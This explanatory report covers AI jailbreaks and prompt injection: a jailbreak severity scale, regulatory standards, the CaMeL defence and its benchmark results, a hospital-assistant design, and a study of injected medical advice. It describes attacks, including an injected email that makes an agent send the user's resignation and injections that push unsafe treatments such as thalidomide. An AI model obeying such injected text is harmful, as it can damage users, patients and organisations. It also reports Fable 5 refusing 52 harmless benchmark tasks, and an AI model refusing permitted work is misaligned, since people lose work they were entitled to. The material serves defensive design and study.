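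Finding a vulnerability can belong to either of the middle groups, depending on whether another model could have found it. A classifier can't easily determine that from the request, since even the user may not know what is in the code. Writing an exploit may be a crime or a professional's normal work, depending on who has given permission. Anthropic says it expects to block such work until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

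Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it flags a request, the user gets a notice and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the extra false alarms, so nobody outside the company can work out how much ordinary work the fix disrupts.

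During the suspension, Moussouris had predicted a trade-off like this, arguing that any fix would make the model less useful to people who defend software. After Fable 5 returned, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". She argues that software flaws remain whether or not a model is allowed to look for them, so blocking defenders leaves more flaws for attackers to find. Her argument is stronger if attackers have other tools that are as good, because mistakenly blocking a defender then has almost no benefit.

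### A scale for severity

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak is. On 30 June it proposed four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

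| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist knowledge or months of work to find | Already public |

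Anthropic then published a fuller version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it calls an early draft. The scale adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

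A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. Anthropic's evidence would put Amazon's bypass at CJS-0, even though it was easy to use. Sacks would presumably have given it a high score for capability gain, because he thought it gave access to Mythos's abilities. They could have used the scale to identify which experiment to run, although the scale itself wouldn't have settled their disagreement.

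Capability gain also depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

That is a sensible way to decide whether blocking one model would help, but it doesn't measure total risk. If one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's model become less severe on this scale, even though the public is in more danger. A government concerned with total risk would also have to track the baseline set by other available models. It might not want developers to rate the severity of jailbreaks of their own models.

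### Which standard makes sense?

A government could easily write a rule against all jailbreaks, but no developer could show that it had complied, because testing can't prove that a model has none. Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance isn't currently possible for any company. It has an interest in saying so, but the UK AI Security Institute's tests support the claim. The impossibility proofs about filters are weaker evidence, because they concern specially constructed models or assume that users can already decode the answers.

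Sacks described a more modest demand, to fix one bypass or withdraw the model, and Anthropic eventually fixed the bypass. Applying that demand to every new bypass, however, would come close to requiring models that cannot be jailbroken. Developers would repeatedly have to withdraw models while they worked on repairs, and Anthropic argued that such a standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

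A government may still decide that some abilities are too dangerous to release behind any safeguard that can fail. It should then set a limit on ability that developers know before release. One official told Axios about a similar approach, in which any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. The administration would check that national security systems were ready for the model. This approach doesn't need perfect safeguards, because the government prepares for the possibility that they will fail.

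Forbidding only universal jailbreaks would be more realistic, and Anthropic said in June that nobody had found one for Fable 5. But it also expected that somebody eventually would, so an absolute rule would only postpone the problem. Much would also depend on how "universal" is defined. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the UK institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges within hours, and extended it to longer tasks within days. Whether that jailbreak counts as universal depends on how many kinds of harmful request a universal jailbreak must unlock. The rule would also not cover a narrow jailbreak that enabled one terrible act.

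The most workable standard is a minimum effort needed to jailbreak the model. A regulator could require that testers of stated skill, with stated tools, fail to find a serious jailbreak within a set time or budget. FAR.AI's estimates of search costs and the UK institute's counts of expert hours are already rough measures of this kind. The minimum could be higher for biological weapons than for ordinary hacking, and much higher if the expected attacker is a foreign intelligence service. Testers would have to repeat the tests as automated attacks improve.

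A rule based on cost should count only jailbreaks that provide a substantial capability gain. Amazon's bypass was cheap, so the model would have failed a rule based on cost alone, even if the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from Haiku 4.5. The rule also needs a time limit for repairs, because others can reuse a jailbreak once someone has found it. If one costs $100,000 to discover and 1,000 people use it before the developer blocks it, the cost per attacker is $100. Finally, the rule should limit wrongly blocked requests. Otherwise, a developer could pass by making the model refuse nearly everything to do with security.

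The conditions under which Fable 5 returned contain no such thresholds. They commit Anthropic to finding problems, cooperating and reporting, all of which it can do while its model still has jailbreaks. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed but didn't want this to become the long-term default, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. In August, White House officials reportedly finished the outline of a framework for testing new models before release, but companies would take part voluntarily, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

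## How should sensitive applications be built if the weakness remains?

The dispute over Fable 5 was about people who might deliberately misuse a model. A company that builds a language model into its software also faces the danger that an outsider may use the model to harm the company or its customers. An attacker can do this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model reads. The risk is greatest when the model reads text from strangers and can also access private data or take actions such as sending emails or making payments.

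Programmers have dealt with a similar problem. Many websites store their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Careless sites used to paste whatever a visitor typed into a command, so a visitor could type a command of their own and read or change the whole database. Parameterised queries solve this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text only as data, even if it contains a command.

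David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) why language models have no such fix. A model receives its instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. Suppose a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to ignore instructions in it, but the model learns only a tendency to do so, which an attacker can try to overcome.

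This diagnosis concerns how the model takes in text, so it is more specific than blaming "the nature of deep learning". A new design might separate instructions from data more firmly. But the data still has to influence the output for the model to do tasks like summarising an email, and it is hard to allow that influence while ruling out every harmful kind.

### Will anyone solve prompt injection?

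David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. The admission deserves some weight because OpenAI was selling a browser with a built-in AI agent and had an interest in saying the opposite.

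OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in that agent. In one demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks it had found.

Neither organisation has since become more confident that prompt injection can be eliminated. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), published in March, recommends building systems so that a successful attack can do only limited damage. In May, the NCSC and agencies from four other countries issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them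 broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. In June, Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes lists of common software risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

Models have nevertheless improved, and GPT-6 Astra resisted nearly every injection in OpenAI's tests. But an attacker can send hundreds of emails for almost nothing.

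Safety classifiers are also less useful here than against requests for help with weapons, because an injected instruction may look like ordinary office work. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack, written as a routine email about a company restructuring, that worked half the time in testing. The company says filters usually miss attacks this well developed, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

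### Limits that don't depend on the model

A developer who can't rely on the model has to limit what an attacker gains by controlling it. David C suggests assuming that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the model has. The NCSC blog also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. A model that reads emails from strangers therefore shouldn't have access to any tools that a stranger couldn't use.

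OpenAI looks for combinations of a "source", which lets an attacker influence the model, and a "sink", which is an ability the attacker could use to do harm. An email from a stranger is a source, and the ability to send data to an outside website is a sink. Blocking either one stops the attack. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

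Strict privilege limits can prevent useful work, because an assistant often has to read a stranger's message and then do something the stranger couldn't. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to make this safer by splitting the job between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the untrusted text. It writes a short program that sets out every step.
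2. A second model reads the untrusted text and answers questions about it. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it can apply rules such as "never email private data to someone who isn't allowed to see it".

Suppose a user asks for some meeting notes to be summarised and the summary emailed to a colleague. The program finds the notes, has the second model summarise them, and emails the summary to that colleague. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email them to a competitor, the second model may be fooled, but the program has no step that emails a competitor. The attacker can still distort the summary. If the planner wrote a program with several branches, the attacker may also be able to influence which one runs.

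The protection therefore comes from ordinary software, and it works even if the second model falls for every injection it reads.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo is a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL originally completed 77% of them with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025). Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent passes work to several specialised agents. They gave each agent its own copy of CaMeL, with no extra security rules, and ran 949 attacks on each model in each setup. They measured usefulness separately, on 97 tasks without attacks.

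| Model | Attacks that succeed: no defence | Attacks that succeed: CaMeL | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Fable 5's completion rates cover only 45 tasks because it refused the other 52, which were harmless. The team suspects it associated the well-known benchmark with attacks. Including the refusals lowers its completion rate from 69.1% to 53.6%.

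Averaged over the five models, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all of that improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, and its task completion rate fell by 13 percentage points with it, so these figures alone give a developer using GPT-5.5 no reason to adopt CaMeL. However, the attacks weren't adapted to their targets, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which people succeeded against every leading model tested. A fixed benchmark also can't measure protection against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which is where CaMeL is most valuable.

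Most of the lost usefulness came from having to plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent that opens a document and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, while CaMeL can do so only if the planner allowed for that possibility. Stronger models generally lost less, though not always. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5's score fell from 88.4% to 67.0%, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 87.5% to 82.1%. CaMeL also takes longer to run than simple filters, as *ToolFence* (2026) reports, partly because the planner has to write a whole program.

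The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the boundary between agents. One agent handled a web page safely as data, then included the page's text in a request to another agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by making agents send untrusted data separately from instructions, much as parameterised queries do. After this change, no attack succeeded, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66.0%.

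False information is harder to deal with than false instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that falsified data succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its security rules switched on. This was partly due to a fault in how the software tracked untrusted data, which should be fixable. But even a perfect version of CaMeL couldn't determine whether a statement in an email is true.

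### A hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital with 20,000 patients uses a language model to read incoming messages and update prescriptions. Most messages are requests to renew a medicine. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions, and the model follows them.

If a single model reads the messages and has full access to the hospital's records, the attacker can change any patient's prescriptions and may also be able to steal records. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an article about health systems, gives the example of a poorly secured model that reveals which patients have HIV. Even if the model resists nearly every injection, one success could affect all 20,000 people.

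The hospital can first limit the assistant to the record of whoever sent the message. Its software has to identify the sender from their login, because a sender can claim to be anyone in a message. The attacker can then reach only one record, though a patient whose login is stolen would still be at risk.

Next, the hospital can separate planning from reading. When a nurse asks the assistant to handle the morning's renewals, the planner writes a program that has the second model extract the name and dose of the medicine from each message. Ordinary code then checks that they match one of the patient's current prescriptions and that a renewal is due. If so, the program renews the prescription. Otherwise, it forwards the message to a nurse. An injected message can make the second model report the wrong medicine, but the code will reject anything the patient isn't already taking.

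| Design | Worst result of one successful injection | Patients at risk |
|---|---|---|
| One model with full access | Dangerous changes to any prescription, theft of any record | 20,000 |
| Access only to the sender's record | Dangerous changes to that patient's prescriptions | 1 |
| Separate planner and reader, with checks in code | An unwanted renewal of a current medicine at the current dose | 1 |
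| The same, with a doctor's approval | An unwanted renewal that the doctor fails to notice | 1 |

Each row of the table includes the protections in the rows above it. The figures depend on the login system and the checking code working, so the hospital would have to test those as carefully as any other medical software.

These protections limit what the application can do and add work for doctors. If a patient writes that the new tablets cause dizziness, somebody has to judge what to do, and a program written in advance can do little except pass the message on. If the hospital receives 200 renewal requests a day and a doctor spends 15 seconds on each, approval takes 50 minutes a day. A doctor who has approved hundreds of correct renewals may also stop reading them properly. Ordinary code should display the original message and the exact change on the approval screen, because an injection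 could corrupt a summary written by the model.

The hospital could save some of the doctor's time by requiring approval only for acts that are hard to undo, such as sending out a medical record, which can't be taken back once a stranger has it. The hospital can reverse a prescription renewal until the pharmacy hands over the medicine, so delaying renewals by a few hours would give staff a chance to catch mistakes.

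David C's rule about privileges leads to a stricter design. Patients can't change their own prescriptions, so a model reading a patient's message shouldn't be able to either. It could only submit a request, as the patient could. The joint guidance would probably rule out using the assistant for prescriptions at all, since this isn't a low-risk, non-sensitive task. That caution seems right for dose changes and new medicines, but automation may be reasonable for renewals at the same dose, because the checks in code leave an attacker so little to gain.

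### When the advice itself is harmful

Limits on what a model can do don't help when the harm comes from what it tells people. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of harm in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *JAMA Network Open*. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks for advice. On each of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), they ran every scenario three times with an injection and three times without, for a total of 216 six-turn conversations. The injected text promoted an unsuitable treatment, in some cases by citing invented studies or guidelines.

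The models recommended the unsafe treatment at the fourth turn in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%), and in 4 of the 108 without one. With an injection, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini did so every time. Claude did so in 30 of its 36 conversations, but refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The bad advice persisted to the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 conversations with an injection.

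Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, using a different injection method. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four. The attack can therefore work on such models, but five attempts are too few to tell how often it would, since even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as about 50%.

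This second test assumed an unusually powerful attacker, whose malicious code in the patient's browser added text to the patient's message before the model received it. Someone with that much control could instead change the answer on the patient's screen. The injected text was also part of the user's own message, so the test didn't measure how well models resist instructions in material from outsiders. The test gives more support to the claim that models will accept false medical evidence than to the claim that a stranger could easily supply it.

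Lee and colleagues think that filtering the model's recommendations is a poor main defence, because injected advice can look like normal medical reasoning. It did in the scenarios where the model recommended red ginseng for diabetes. But simple rules can often catch the most dangerous mistakes, as they can with prescriptions. For example, ordinary software could compare every medicine in an answer with the patient's record and block thalidomide for anyone who is pregnant.

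### Do most applications need a robust model?

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a paper at the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies shouldn't pay for a model that resists attack. If attacks are rare, such a model's extra mistakes on ordinary inputs can do more harm than the attacks would.

They make the argument with a simple formula. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as normal ones. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

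(1 − p) · cₙ · z = p · cₐ · (A − z)

The left side is the harm from the extra ordinary mistakes, and the right side is the harm avoided when attacks fail. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this simplifies to z = Ap. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

The formula suggests that a hospital that limits access properly may not need the robust model. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, and making it robust would lower its accuracy by five percentage points. The robust model is then worthwhile only if a successful attack does about 555 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. An attack that reaches 20,000 patients could easily do that much harm, but one that can only renew one patient's medicine could not.

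Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight reported attacks and found that simpler protections would have dealt with most of them. In one, criminals obtained $77 million by fooling a Chinese tax office's facial recognition system with stolen photographs and deepfakes. Registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have worked better than making the face recogniser more robust. They point out that someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the written record.

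Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on. Antivirus software is another hard case, because attackers can buy the product and take it apart. (A hospital that runs an open-weight model has a similar problem, since attackers can practise on an identical copy.) Raff and colleagues also expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest way in, as companies fix their other weaknesses.

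Their argument works well for a model that reads only a company's own data, or whose mistakes somebody will notice and correct. It works less well for agents that read messages from strangers. None of the eight cases was a prompt injection. Raff and colleagues think attacks are unlikely partly because they require expertise and knowledge of the target. In tests they cite, attackers with imperfect knowledge of an image model succeeded at most a third of the time. But a prompt injection can be an ordinary email, and its author doesn't need to know anything about the model's parameters.

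The share of inputs that are attacks also isn't fixed, because criminals will send more attacks if they make money from them. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. Raff and colleagues say hospitals have so far seen little of this kind of attack because ransomware brings in more money for less effort. An assistant with full access to patient records could make such attacks more worthwhile.

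Some simpler protections aren't available to these agents either. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring people to register with a credit card before using a model, but an assistant that reads incoming email has to accept text from anyone. Limits on access can replace a robust model for a hospital's renewals because the task is narrow, but strict limits would remove much of the purpose of a browser agent that can read any website and act in all of its user's accounts. OpenAI advises people to keep its agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to give it specific instructions, which makes it safer mainly by reducing what it does.
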